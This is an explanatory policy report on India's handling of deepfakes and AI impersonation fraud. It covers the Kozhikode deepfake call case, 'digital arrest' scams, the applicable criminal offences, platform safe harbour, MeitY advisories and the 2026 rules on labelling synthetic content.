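# How India regulates deepfakes and AI impersonation fraud, and what has worked

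## What are deepfakes and AI impersonation fraud, and which Indian laws apply to them?

A deepfake is a picture, recording or video made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The word combines "deep learning", the branch of AI behind the technique, with "fake". In AI impersonation fraud, a fraudster uses a cloned voice, a generated face or a fabricated video to pose as someone else and get the victim to pay.

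India deals with deepfakes and AI impersonation fraud through largely separate systems. The central government regulates deepfakes mainly by placing duties on the online services that carry them, and since February 2026 those duties have included labelling and fast removal. Fraud is mostly handled by the police, banks and phone companies. In the "digital arrest" scam, callers pose as police or judges and keep the victim on a video call until the victim pays. Politicians and newspapers often discuss this fraud alongside deepfakes, although it doesn't require AI.

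### Swapping a face, cloning a voice

The older method of face-swapping trains a program on many pictures of two people. One part of the program learns to reduce a face to a compact description of its pose, expression and lighting. Two other parts each learn to redraw one person's face from such a description. The forger films himself, runs the footage through the first part, and feeds the resulting descriptions to the part that redraws the other person. This produces the other person's face with the forger's expressions. Newer programs, already trained on very large collections of faces, need only one photograph of the target. Some work fast enough to alter a webcam feed during a live call.

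To clone a voice, a program trained on thousands of speakers turns a sample of someone's speech into numbers that capture its pitch, timbre and accent. Less than a minute of clear audio can be enough. A speech generator then reads any typed text in that voice. The fraudster can also talk into a microphone while software keeps the words and timing but changes the sound to the cloned voice, which suits a conversation better than typing.

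The fraudster needs a photograph, a sample of speech and a few personal facts, all of which people post on social media. The software costs little. South First's *AI-based deepfake fraud case* (2023) found a website that charged $4 an hour, and put the price of a basic deepfake at about $20 and a good one at $80. A phone number and a bank account that can't be traced to the fraudster are harder to buy.

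In 2023 two experts told the fact-checking site Newschecker why they did not expect such fraud to spread quickly. Hitesh Dharamdasani, a security specialist, thought each attempt took too much manual work. S. Harishankar, who ran cyber operations for the Kerala police, said the tools could not imitate Indian languages and dialects, so the targets were mostly retired, better-off people who used English. Both limits have since weakened considerably, because commercial voice software can now produce speech in the more widely spoken Indian languages and programs can carry on a phone conversation.

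### Four harms

Sexual deepfakes harm the person they depict even if no viewer believes them. The best-known Indian case, which was milder than most, was a late-2023 video that put the face of the actress Rashmika Mandanna on the body of Zara Patel, a social media influencer. The video was not pornographic, but it set off protests across the country, and Connected to India reported that the Delhi police opened a case for forgery, harm to reputation, identity theft and violation of privacy.

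Political deception targets an audience, and the line between use and abuse is harder to draw. South First gives two examples. In February 2020 the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs nationally, released deepfakes of its own politician Manoj Tiwari to reach voters who spoke different languages. Tiwari had approved the videos. In April 2023 Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, a politician in Tamil Nadu, said that blackmailers had fabricated audio clips to discredit him. His case points to a different problem, which is that once convincing fakes exist, anyone can call an embarrassing recording fake, and the public has little means of checking.

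Fake investment advertisements use a famous person's face to sell a fraudulent trading scheme. The celebrity loses some reputation, and viewers who deposit money lose their savings. AI makes the pitch more persuasive, but scammers can do without it. For example, Newschecker fact-checked an invented newspaper interview with the industrialist Gautam Adani that promoted a cryptocurrency scam. This harm differs from the others because a platform may have accepted payment to show the fake.

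Fraudsters also use deepfakes to impersonate people on calls, where the fake has one viewer and may last half a minute. Some use them to fool a machine instead of a person. Lokmat Times' *Social media photos to fake loans* (2026) reports that, according to the Ahmedabad police, one gang used deepfake videos to get past the identity checks of Aadhaar, the national identity number, change victims' registered phone numbers and borrow in their names.

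The distinction between posted fakes and live calls matters for everything India has tried since. Moderators can label or delete sexual fakes, political fakes and fraudulent advertisements because platforms host them as files. A live call leaves no file on a platform to delete, and the criminal making it will not label it.

### The Kozhikode call

At 5:45 a.m. on 9 July 2023, a call from an unknown number woke P. S. Radhakrishnan, a 72-year-old in Kozhikode, Kerala, who had retired from the state-owned mining company Coal India. Someone then messaged him on WhatsApp, claiming to be a colleague he had known for forty years, and they moved to an audio call. Radhakrishnan told Newschecker that the voice was the one he remembered, including the Telugu accent, and that the caller even corrected him on a detail about a mutual friend.

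The caller, posing as a friend, asked for Rs 40,000 (roughly $490 at the time) for a relative's operation in Mumbai. Radhakrishnan had read about online fraud, so he asked for a video call. He told The News Minute, for its article *WhatsApp video call from 'friend' turns out to be deep fake*, that the call lasted half a minute and showed only a face in close-up. The face was unusually bright, but the lips and eyes moved naturally. The caller said he was at an airport and about to board. Radhakrishnan sent the money through Google Pay. When the caller asked for another Rs 35,000, he rang his friend's saved number and found that his friend knew nothing about it.

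Other former colleagues had received similar calls, but none of them paid. One, in Pune, had talked for half an hour with a man who claimed to be Radhakrishnan. Police later concluded that the fraudster had taken Radhakrishnan's number from a WhatsApp group of former employees, according to Business Today's *Former Coal India employee robbed of Rs 40,000 through deepfake call scam* (2023).

Detectives traced the payment to an account at Jio's payments bank in Ahmedabad, Gujarat, and from there to an RBL Bank account belonging to an online gaming company in Goa, Onmanorama (2023) reported. South First reported that the money went to RBL first and then to a trading company in Goa's capital. Police believed the suspect gambled with the gaming company and wanted the money to look like winnings, according to Business Today. He had opened several other accounts, most of them with the names and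 Aadhaar cards of slum dwellers, police told Kerala Kaumudi (2023). Police traced the SIM card used for the WhatsApp call to a farmer in a village 115 km from Ahmedabad, who had once given his identity card to a roadside SIM seller.

It is unclear when Radhakrishnan got his money back. Deccan Herald reported that the police had recovered it, but South First reported on 26 July that they were still promising a refund, because the money had left the suspect's account before the bank froze it. The police took four months to make their first arrest. The Hindu reported that by January 2024 they had arrested four people and seized more than 30 SIM cards, and that the prime suspect was already in Delhi's Tihar jail over a similar case. Onmanorama (2024) reported that the Kozhikode court had extended his remand and allowed the Kerala police to question him there.

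Police and press called this the first AI fraud in the country, on little evidence. The investigating officer had asked WhatsApp whether the caller used a deepfake, and told South First that he could not be sure until the company replied. WhatsApp encrypts calls and does not record them, so it probably could not have confirmed this. Harishankar guessed that the caller used free or cheap software to animate a single flat image, perhaps an ordinary audio editor for the voice, and research into the victim and his friends. The description of the face makes a deepfake likely, but nobody seems to have had a recording to examine.

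### A digital arrest, step by step

Indian law has no such thing as a "digital arrest". *Digital Arrest*, an article from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, describes how the scam usually unfolds. It begins with a routine-sounding phone call about a parcel or a bank's identity check. The caller, or a supposed superior, then claims to speak for the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), the customs service or Interpol and accuses the victim of money laundering or drug trafficking. The callers send forged warrants by WhatsApp, threaten arrest, frozen accounts and a cancelled passport, and forbid the victim to talk to family or a lawyer. They keep the victim on camera, sometimes for days, according to IndiaSpend's *How India's Cyber Crime Incidence Is Rising*. Finally they ask for a "security deposit" or "bail", and once it arrives they cut contact, split the money among many accounts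 and move it abroad.

The Goan's *Kerala man arrested by Goa police in 'digital arrest' case* reports that a resident of Quepem lost Rs 1.05 crore (10.5 million rupees) to a caller with a fake warrant. Police say that Rs 24 lakh (2.4 million) of it went into one man's account, which they linked to 13 cases in 10 states. The account looks like a mule account, one that criminals use to pass on stolen money. The police statement did not mention AI.

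The Quepem fraud did not need AI. The victim had presumably never met the officer on the screen, so the caller did not have to look and sound like someone the victim knew, as the Kozhikode caller did when posing as a friend of forty years. The fraud could rely on a uniform, an office backdrop, a forged document, and the victim's fear and isolation. AI can make such calls more convincing, for instance by giving the caller the face of a real police chief, and NITI Aayog lists "doctored videos" among the props. But because digital arrests can be carried out without AI, the number of digital arrests should not be treated as the number of AI frauds.

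### The offences

Police use two statutes in these cases. The Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act) covers crimes committed with computers and phones. The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS), which Parliament passed in 2023, is the criminal code that replaced the colonial-era Indian Penal Code in July 2024.

| Section | Conduct | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| IT Act 66C | Identity theft: dishonest use of another person's password, electronic signature or "unique identification feature" | 3 years |
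| IT Act 66D | Cheating by personation through a phone or computer | 3 years |
| IT Act 66E | Taking or publishing images of a person's private parts without consent | 3 years |
| IT Act 67 | Publishing obscene material electronically | 3 years on first conviction |
| IT Act 67A | Publishing sexually explicit material electronically | 5 years on first conviction |
| BNS 318 | Cheating that leads the victim to hand over property | 7 years |
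| BNS 319 | Cheating by personation | 5 years |
| BNS 204 | Posing as a public servant | 3 years, with a minimum of 6 months |
| BNS 294 | Selling or displaying obscene material, including in electronic form | 2 years on first conviction |

None of these offences requires the use of AI. Under section 66D, which itlaw.in reprints, a prosecutor must show that the accused cheated by pretending to be someone else and used a communication device to do it. This is why the Kozhikode police could register their first information report (FIR), the document that opens a criminal investigation, under sections 66C and 66D and the old code's cheating section before they knew whether the face was a deepfake. The drawback is that counts of 66D charges don't separate deepfake fraud from other impersonation, since the charge is the same whether the caller used a face-swapping program or a rented uniform.

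An explanation to section 319 of the BNS extends the offence to impersonating imaginary people, so it covers a scammer who poses as an invented inspector (lawx.in, *Section 319 of The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023*). Section 204, also on lawx.in, fits the digital arrest scam even more closely and covers attempts as well as completed acts.

Sexual deepfakes fit these laws less neatly. Section 66E concerns images of a person's own private parts, and in a face-swap the body belongs to somebody else, though the Delhi police still charged it in the Mandanna case. Sections 67 and 67A cover generated images, but they punish obscenity whether or not the person depicted consented. Identity theft under Section 66C comes closest to the victim's complaint, if a court accepts a face or a voice as a "unique identification feature". In the Parliament of India's copy of the text, that phrase follows "electronic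 signature" and "password".

In a ministerial reply reported by Outlook Money, the government cited section 353 of the BNS, on misinformation and public mischief, for political deepfakes, and section 111, on organised crime, for gangs. Some victims go to the civil courts instead. The singer Asha Bhosle sued in the Bombay High Court in 2025 over AI copies of her voice.

### Safe harbour

The police can use criminal law against the person who made a fake, if they can find them. The central provision for the service that carried it is section 79 of the IT Act, which covers intermediaries, meaning services that carry or host other people's content, such as social networks and messaging apps. Under section 79, an intermediary is not liable for what its users post, a protection lawyers call safe harbour. The section's text is in the *Base de données sur la législation*, a database of the United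 Nations Office on Drugs and Crime.

The protection applies only if the service acts as a conduit or host, which broadly means that it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or alter the content. The service must also observe "due diligence" and follow the government's guidelines. It loses the protection if it helped in the unlawful act, or if it fails to remove unlawful material "expeditiously" after learning of it or receiving a government notice.

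A company that loses safe harbour commits no crime by doing so, but it can be held liable under other laws if a prosecutor or claimant proves a case. The government has a great deal of leverage because it decides by rule what "due diligence" requires. It did so in the IT Rules of 2021 and again in the 2026 amendments on synthetically generated information (SGI), the legal term for AI-made or AI-altered audio and visual content that appears real.

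### No deepfake statute

India has no standalone law on deepfakes, as the legal publisher Mondaq notes, and in early December 2026 there was no sign that one was close. In July, the IT Secretary, S. Krishnan, said that existing law had so far been adequate for deepfakes but that the time had probably come for separate AI legislation (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). In August, a BJP member of Parliament planned a bill with penalties for the misuse of deepfakes (Hindustan Times, *BJP MP to propose bills seeking age checks for children*, 2026). It was a private member's bill, meaning the government did not sponsor it, and Parliament has not passed one since 1970.

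The government's own effort had not reached the drafting stage. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. It was still not out on 6 December, and the ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). Parliament next sits on 21 December, for ten days.

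### Who does what

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) writes the IT Rules and can order platforms to block content under section 69A of the IT Act. The Ministry of Home Affairs runs the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), which operates the national reporting portal and trains police. NITI Aayog counted more than 98,000 officers trained through I4C's online courses. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) regulates banks and payment companies, including the checks they make before opening an account. The Department of Telecommunications regulates phone companies, including the checks they make before issuing a SIM card.

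None of these bodies ordinarily investigates fraud. The Constitution assigns police and public order to the states, so state police investigate victims' complaints. I4C can coordinate but not take over. The CBI, the central investigating agency, generally needs a state's consent or a court order to investigate there.

The Kozhikode fraud used a WhatsApp account (overseen by MeitY), a SIM card in a farmer's name (overseen by the telecom department) and a chain of bank accounts (overseen by the RBI). The Kerala police investigated. The case involved Rs 40,000, yet an inspector and his team spent ten days in Gujarat, others went to Goa, and the court had to bring the prime suspect from a jail in Delhi.

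## What have government advisories on deepfakes asked for, and are they binding?

India had no rule written for AI-made content until February 2026. For more than two years before that, MeitY relied on advisories, which are letters telling platforms what the ministry expects under the existing IT Rules. The Election Commission, the constitutional body that runs national and state elections, sent similar letters to political parties. A ministry can issue an advisory in days, without consulting anyone or going to Parliament, but an advisory has little legal force of its own. In March 2026, MeitY proposed a rule that would give advisories some legal force.

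### After the Mandanna video

On 7 November 2023, as the Rashmika Mandanna video spread, MeitY wrote to Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and other large platforms. It asked them to make reasonable efforts to identify misinformation and deepfakes and to remove them within 36 hours of a report, according to the official statement in Deccan Herald's *Rashmika Mandanna deepfake video*. IANS's *Rashmika deepfake video* gave the deadline as 24 hours. Both deadlines were already in the 2021 Rules, which at the time gave platforms 24 hours to act on a complaint from someone being impersonated, including through morphed images, and 36 hours to act on a court order or government notice.

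The ministry also reminded platforms of the prison term under section 66D of the IT Act, but that section punishes the impersonator, so it was little threat to a company that had only hosted a video. The ministry had sent a similar caution in February 2023, according to Outlook Business' *Centre sends out advisory to social media intermediaries over deepfakes*.

Later that November Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned about deepfakes, and Vaishnaw, the IT minister, promised dedicated regulations. No draft had appeared by late December, according to JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023). Instead, on 26 December MeitY sent a second, longer advisory, this time to all intermediaries. It followed a month of meetings between the companies and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister. In the official release, which FinTech BizNews'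 *Comply With IT Rules, Intermediaries Advised* (2023) reprinted, Chandrasekhar described the advisory's contents as procedures the companies had "agreed to".

The December advisory rested on rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules, which requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep users from posting 11 kinds of harmful or prohibited content, including misinformation and impersonation. According to Digital Policy Alert, MeitY asked platforms to explain this list clearly in their user agreements, when people register and regularly afterwards. According to a ministerial reply to the upper house of Parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2024), platforms were also asked to let victims, or anyone acting for them, report violations inside the app. They were to obey the Grievance Appellate Committee, a government-appointed body that hears users' appeals against moderation decisions, and to keep out advertisements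 for illegal loan and betting apps.

MeitY warned that platforms that did not comply would lose safe harbour, and told the Rajya Sabha that it was monitoring them regularly. Another parliamentary reply describes a "zero tolerance policy" aimed at "100% compliance". Outsiders had trouble checking any of this because the ministry would not give the press the full text of its letter. There is no public sign that any platform lost safe harbour for failing to comply.

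### Permission to release a model

In February 2024 a user asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Modi was a fascist and posted the answer, which was that some experts had described his policies as fascist. Chandrasekhar said the answer broke rule 3(1)(b) and several criminal laws. Google replied that it had moved quickly to fix the problem and that Gemini was not always reliable on politics and current events.

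MeitY's next advisory, dated 1 March 2024, went well beyond deepfakes. It told companies to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users an AI model that was still under test or otherwise unreliable, to warn users that the output might be wrong, and to make sure their models did not discriminate or threaten the integrity of elections. Companies whose tools could produce misinformation or deepfakes were also told to label the output or embed a permanent identifier in it. Companies had 15 days to report what they had done.

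The ministry presented all this as due diligence under the IT Act and the 2021 Rules, but neither contains a permit system for software. Every generative model is unreliable to some degree, so the demand, read literally, covered the whole industry. Start-up founders and investors protested. On 4 March Chandrasekhar said on X that the advisory was meant for large platforms and did not apply to start-ups, but the letter contained no such exemption. He also described permission and labelling as a kind of insurance for companies against lawsuits from their customers.

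On 15 March MeitY replaced the letter with a version that dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day report but kept the warnings, labels and embedded identifiers. It is hard to say what the first letter achieved in its two weeks. Google announced on 12 March that Gemini would decline many questions about the Indian election, possibly in response, but it had announced a similar policy for its chatbot in December 2023, before either letter. The request for labels and identifiers mattered more in the long run, because the 2026 rules on synthetically generated information made both compulsory.

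### Advisories to political parties

India's 2024 general election ran from 19 April to 1 June. On 2 May the Delhi High Court declined to order the Election Commission to act against deepfakes in the middle of the vote, and left the Commission to decide on the petitioners' request. Four days later, with two of the seven rounds of voting over, the Commission told parties not to publish deepfakes. If a party learned that it had posted one, it had three hours to take it down. The Commission also told parties to warn the members responsible and report fake accounts to the platforms.

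In January 2025, before the Delhi state election, the Commission asked parties to label AI-generated images, audio and video in their campaigns. In October 2025, before the Bihar election, it specified that a label had to cover at least 10% of the visible area of an image or video, or the first 10% of an audio clip's running time. Parties also had to name whoever was responsible for the material, keep records of it for inspection, and avoid any content that misrepresented a person's face or voice without consent. The three-hour deadline stayed in place. Under these terms, the BJP could still have released its approved Manoj Tiwari videos of 2020, with a label.

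Unlike MeitY, the Commission relies on Article 324 of the Constitution, which puts it in charge of conducting elections. It can reprimand parties or bar a candidate from campaigning for a few days. But its letters bind parties, and much campaign material comes from supporters' accounts that no party admits to running. Whether parties comply is largely unknown, because the Commission does not appear to have published a count of the deepfakes they removed within three hours or of penalties for missing labels. In September 2025, opponents of a well-known AI video depicting Modi's late mother went to the Patna High Court without waiting for the Commission, and the court ordered the Congress party to take the video down.

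### What a platform risks by ignoring one

The guidelines platforms must follow to keep safe harbour are those the government "prescribes". In an Indian statute, "prescribed" means set out in rules, which the government must publish in the official gazette and lay before Parliament. An advisory goes through neither step, so a platform that ignores one breaks the law only if it also breaks the rule the advisory restates.

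The December 2023 warning was accurate in that a platform could lose safe harbour if it left up a morphed image after a victim complained, but this was true under the 2021 Rules with or without an advisory. A company that released an untested model without permission in early March 2024 would have broken no rule. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) says that before 2026, platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without a clearly defined statutory consequence. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the ministry's letters on generative AI lacked statutory force and the government did not enforce them thoroughly.

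Large companies with staff and advertising revenue in India still have reason to pay attention to advisories, because they will be reluctant to get into a dispute with their regulator. An advisory also shows how the ministry interprets vague phrases such as "reasonable efforts", and that interpretation could matter if a case reached court. In December 2025 the ministry was still threatening platforms with action under the IT Act and the criminal code, this time for lapses over obscene content, according to Storyboard18's *Govt issues advisory to digital platforms on unlawful content* (2025).

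### The draft rule 3(4)

On 30 March 2026 MeitY published a draft Second Amendment to the IT Rules. Its new rule 3(4) would require an intermediary to comply with any "clarification, advisory, order, direction, standard operating procedure, code of practice or guideline" that the ministry issues in writing about the platform duties in Part II of the Rules. Compliance would become part of due diligence under section 79, so a platform could lose safe harbour solely for ignoring an advisory.

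The draft requires each instrument to name its legal basis, state whom it covers and what they must do, and be consistent with the Act and the Rules. In *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders* (2026), MeitY called the changes "clarificatory and procedural" and said they would improve legal certainty and make its directions easier to enforce. This argument has some merit, because vague phrases in rules, such as "reasonable efforts", leave platforms unsure what they must do, and a binding clarification could settle a point without a new round of rule-making. In the same consultation, the ministry proposed that AI labels stay visible throughout a video.

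SFLC.in (Software Freedom Law Center, India), a digital-rights group, asked the ministry to withdraw the draft entirely. Its main legal argument is about who makes law (SFLC.in, 2026). The Constitution allows the state to restrict speech only by "law", and the Supreme Court has held that executive instructions without statutory force do not qualify. Section 87(3) of the Act requires the government to lay rules before Parliament, but Parliament would not see the advisories that rule 3(4) would make binding. The Internet Freedom Foundation, another digital-rights group, argued in a post reported by ThePrint that the Act's rule-making powers do not cover such instruments.

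The dispute is over whether a ministry that can set guidelines by rule may write a rule that lets it set further guidelines by letter. The government's best answer is that each letter must be consistent with the Act and the Rules. That requirement would give a platform grounds to resist another demand like that of 1 March 2024, which had no rule behind it. But the platform would have to make that argument in court with its safe harbour already in doubt, and many would probably comply first. SFLC.in cites the ministry's earlier advisory on AI models as the kind of document that could become legally binding if the ministry reissued it under the new rule.

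SFLC.in also objects that the draft does not require the ministry to consult anyone or publish what it sends. It cites two recent Department of Telecommunications orders, one to pre-install the government's Sanchar Saathi app on phones and one to tie messaging accounts to SIM cards. The department sent both directly to companies, and the public learned of them through the press. This objection seems the easiest to meet, since one more line could require publication, and the December 2023 advisory shows why that would help.

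SFLC.in also argues, less convincingly, that rule 3(4) would lower the standard set in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), where the Supreme Court held that a platform must remove content only once a court order or government notification requires it. But the Court was interpreting the part of section 79 on removal, while rule 3(4) concerns due diligence, a separate condition. The objection would be stronger if the ministry used advisories to demand the removal of particular kinds of post.

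The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works with companies and civil society on human rights in technology, raises this concern in its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026). It argues that the rule would erase the difference between a lawful order and an administrative preference, and that platforms would protect themselves by treating both alike and removing lawful posts, especially those critical of the authorities. It asked the government to withdraw the draft or revise it substantially.

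MeitY has not dropped the idea. A government official said in August 2026 that the ministry might notify rule 3(4) separately from the rest of the draft, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). A rule takes effect only once the government notifies it by publishing the final text in the gazette, and there was no sign of that by early December. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) reported in November that the government was also considering a bigger step, amending section 79 itself so that platforms that use algorithms to rank or promote posts would no longer have blanket protection. Those talks were preliminary, and Parliament would have to pass the change.

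### The protests of October 2026

The ministry has meanwhile kept issuing advisories, and they now cover more than deepfakes. In October 2026 opposition parties and a pressure group called the Cockroach Janta Party called a protest in Delhi for the 10th. They wanted the Chief Election Commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, to resign over a revision of the electoral rolls that they said had illegally removed 130 million people. Two days before the protest, MeitY sent large platforms an advisory on false, manipulated or out-of-context material about the protests. It asked them to prioritise complaints from the police and other authorised bodies, and to label synthetic content, particularly where it purported to show the events, according to Business Standard's *Govt asks social media firms to act on unlawful content* (2026).

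The labelling request added no new duty, because the February rules already required labels. A second advisory, dated 10 October and addressed only to Meta, had a much weaker legal basis. MeitY asked the company to review how Facebook and Instagram recommend posts, to avoid "disproportionate exposure of users to a single or limited set of narratives". It also asked Meta to add context to pictures of public events. Ministry sources said government agencies had reported that Meta's algorithms favoured one kind of content, according to The New Indian Express' *Centre asks Meta to ensure recommendation systems do not expose users* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Centre asks Meta to review content recommendation system* (2026) reported that the ministry also asked Meta for an account of what it had done, and that digital-rights advocates raised concerns about censorship.

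The IT Rules don't require a platform to balance the political views it recommends, so Meta could decline the request without breaking a rule. Under rule 3(4), it could still argue that the request had no basis in the Rules, but it would risk its safe harbour if a court disagreed. SFLC.in's *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026) documents restrictions on users' posts about the protests. It is hard to tell how much the advisories contributed to these restrictions, because the government can also remove posts through formal notices and blocking orders.

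Two more advisories followed. In early November the government asked streaming services and news sites to take more care in nine areas, including AI-generated content and the time-stamping of footage, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026). In December MeitY asked platforms to tell users when they had restricted a post because of a government notice.

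## What must be labelled as AI-made, how and by whom?

On 10 February 2026 MeitY turned much of what its advisories had requested into binding rules. The *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) took effect ten days later. Services that make realistic synthetic pictures, sound or video must label them. The largest social platforms must ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic, and uploaders must answer, but the rules do not require ordinary users to label anything themselves. A service that fails to comply risks losing its safe harbour.

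### What counts as synthetic

A file has to meet four conditions to count as synthetically generated information (SGI):

- It is audio, an image, a video or some mix of these.
- Someone used a computer to create or alter it "artificially or algorithmically". This isn't limited to AI, as Khaitan & Co (2026), an Indian law firm, points out, so a fake made by hand in a photo editor can count.
- It appears "real, authentic or true".
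- It depicts a person or event in such a way that people would probably take it for a real person or a real event.

A cartoon fails the third condition. A generated picture of an empty beach arguably fails the fourth, because it shows neither a person nor an event. A realistic video of an invented newsreader meets all four, so SGI covers more than deepfakes, which imitate real people. Neither the maker's intention nor the consent of the person shown matters. WITNESS (2025), an international organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, had asked MeitY to cover only material meant to mislead or reasonably likely to do so.

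The rules then exclude three kinds of work:

- **Editing.** Routine or good-faith formatting, colour adjustment, noise reduction, transcription or compression, if it doesn't materially change the substance, context or meaning of the original.
- **Documents and teaching.** Routine or good-faith preparation of documents, presentations, training materials or research, including made-up illustrations, if the result is not a false document or false electronic record.
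- **Accessibility and clarity.** Use of a computer solely to improve things like accessibility, quality, translation or searchability, without generating or altering any material part of the original.

MeitY published answers to common questions about the rules. An unofficial copy, MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, adds cropping and blurring faces or number plates to the permitted edits. Outlook Money (2026) reports that the ministry also allowed steadying a shaky video. These answers have no legal force.

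The exclusion for teaching is harder to apply than the one for editing. A history teacher could probably generate a realistic speech by a dead politician for a lesson without labelling it. If a pupil then posts the clip, the platform cannot tell from the file that the teacher made it in good faith.

### Four examples

A colour-corrected photo is a realistic picture altered by computer, but it needs no label because the exclusion for editing explicitly covers colour adjustment. The exclusion would not apply if the change altered the photo's meaning, for example by reddening a river to suggest a massacre.

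Whether **a dubbed film** needs a label depends on the method. If actors record the dialogue in another language, nobody has generated a voice. If a program reads the translation in a neutral synthetic voice, the exclusion for translation probably applies, as MeitY's answers list translations, subtitles and audio descriptions as outside the definition. The case is harder if software clones the original actor's voice and redraws the lips to match. This is translation, but it also generates a new soundtrack and alters the picture, and the exclusion doesn't apply where a tool changes "any material part". A film distributor could still argue that nobody mistakes a feature film for a real event. That argument wouldn't work for a political speech, so the approved Manoj Tiwari videos of 2020 would probably need a label today.

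**A cloned voice note** is SGI, and MeitY gives voice cloning as an example. If a woman clones her own voice to send a greeting in Tamil, the cloning service has to put a spoken disclosure at the start. The service must not produce the recording if a fraudster clones the voice of a victim's friend to ask for money, because the rules prohibit SGI that misrepresents someone's voice in a way likely to deceive. The service may have only a voice sample and a few typed sentences to tell the two cases apart.

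A satirical AI video that looks real needs a label, even if most viewers get the joke. WITNESS had asked for an exemption for satire, art and journalism that make their context clear, but the final rules have none. In September 2026 millions of people watched an AI video of V. D. Satheesan, Kerala's chief minister, dancing, according to Open Magazine's *Keralam chief minister VD Satheesan Never Danced* (2026). Without a label, such a video could fall into the prohibited category, since it misrepresents a person's conduct and some viewers may believe it. A label makes that less likely. An obviously drawn caricature needs no label because it doesn't look real.

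### What the makers of tools must do

Rule 3(3) covers an intermediary that offers a "computer resource" capable of making or spreading SGI. Under the IT Act, a computer resource includes software. The clearest example is a website that generates pictures or clones voices. Such an intermediary has five tasks.

1. **Block unlawful material.** The service must use "reasonable and appropriate" technical measures to stop users making SGI that breaks any Indian law. The rule names sexual abuse of children, intimate images without consent and other obscene or indecent material. It also names false documents, material on making or obtaining explosives and weapons, and deceptive depictions of people or events.
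2. **Label everything else.** On a picture or video the label has to be "easily noticeable and adequately perceivable". Audio needs a prominent disclosure at the beginning. The rule fixes no wording, size or symbol.
3. **Embed metadata.** The service has to embed permanent metadata, or another technical record of origin, with a unique identifier that points to the tool. This applies only "to the extent technically feasible", a limit that doesn't extend to the visible label.
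4. **Keep both in place.** The service can't let users remove or change the label or metadata. MeitY's answers rule out a "remove watermark" button or an option to export a file without its metadata.
5. **Warn users.** The service must tell them that unlawful SGI can lead to prosecution, removal of the material and loss of their account. It must also warn them that a victim may learn their identity, where the law allows.

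The ban on removing labels applies to the service, not its customers. Someone who downloads a labelled picture and crops off the label does not break rule 3(3), but ordinary criminal law applies if they use the picture to cheat someone.

If a service learns that SGI is circulating without the required label, it must take "expeditious and appropriate action", which can include removing the file or suspending the account. Those measures seem severe for a harmless clip, and the word "appropriate" should allow the service to add the missing label instead.

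### What large platforms must do

Most people come across deepfakes on a social network that had no part in making them. Rule 4(1A) therefore adds duties for a "significant social media intermediary", meaning a social platform with more than 5 million registered users in India. Before a post appears, the platform has to:

1. ask the uploader to declare whether it is SGI;
2. use technical measures to check the answer, taking account of the file's nature, format and source;
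3. show a clear label if either the declaration or the check indicates that the material is synthetic.

MeitY's example is a yes/no question at upload, followed by a search for metadata or signs of AI generation. An honest user can declare AI-made content with one tap, but the platform has to rely on the search to catch users who falsely answer "no". The rules create no penalty for a false answer in itself.

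The rule is less clear about what happens when the check misses a fake. An explanation attached to it limits the platform's responsibility to "reasonable and proportionate" measures, but the same sentence also makes the platform responsible for ensuring that no SGI appears without a declaration or label, which no detection tool could guarantee. The rule also treats a platform as having failed in due diligence if it "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" SGI that breaks the rules. The most sensible reading is that a platform doesn't lose its safe harbour if it honestly misses a fake, but could lose it by leaving up an unlabelled fake it knows about. Indian courts have yet to settle the point.

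The amendment is also meant to protect platforms that screen posts, which might otherwise seem to break section 79's condition against selecting or altering content. The new rule 2(1B) states that removing or blocking material under the rules, including after automated detection, doesn't breach this condition. The rule doesn't mention labelling. A label shown beside a video probably doesn't alter it, but that is harder to argue for a label burned into the picture.

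### From 10% to "prominent"

MeitY has proposed or adopted three standards for the label since October 2025.

| Version | Images and video | Audio | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of 22 October 2025 | Label covering at least 10% of the visible area | Disclosure over the first 10% of the running time | Replaced |
| Rules of 10 February 2026 | Prominent and easily noticeable, with no fixed size | Prominent disclosure at the start, with no fixed length | In force since 20 February 2026 |
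| Proposal of 21 April 2026 | Clearly visible for the whole duration | No change | Still a draft |

The ministry chose the 10% figure itself, and the Election Commission asked parties in Bihar for the same figure that month. Its advantage was that anyone could measure it. On an upright phone video 1,920 pixels tall, the label would have filled a strip 192 pixels deep across the full width of the screen. The figure worked badly for long recordings, since an hour-long audiobook read by a synthetic voice would have opened with six minutes of disclosure.

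The October draft also had a much wider definition. It covered any "information", including text, that a computer had generated or altered and that reasonably appeared authentic, with no exclusions listed. WITNESS told the ministry in November 2025 that this could stigmatise journalists and small creators who use AI for captions or translation. It called the 10% label impractical and proposed icons or other clear marks linked to metadata.

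The final rules dropped the percentage, limited the definition to sound and pictures, and added the exclusions. WITNESS's *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) welcomed all three changes and credited the government with listening to civil society. Khaitan & Co also links the narrower definition to concerns stakeholders raised. The gazette notification gives no reasons, so it is hard to know whose objections mattered most.

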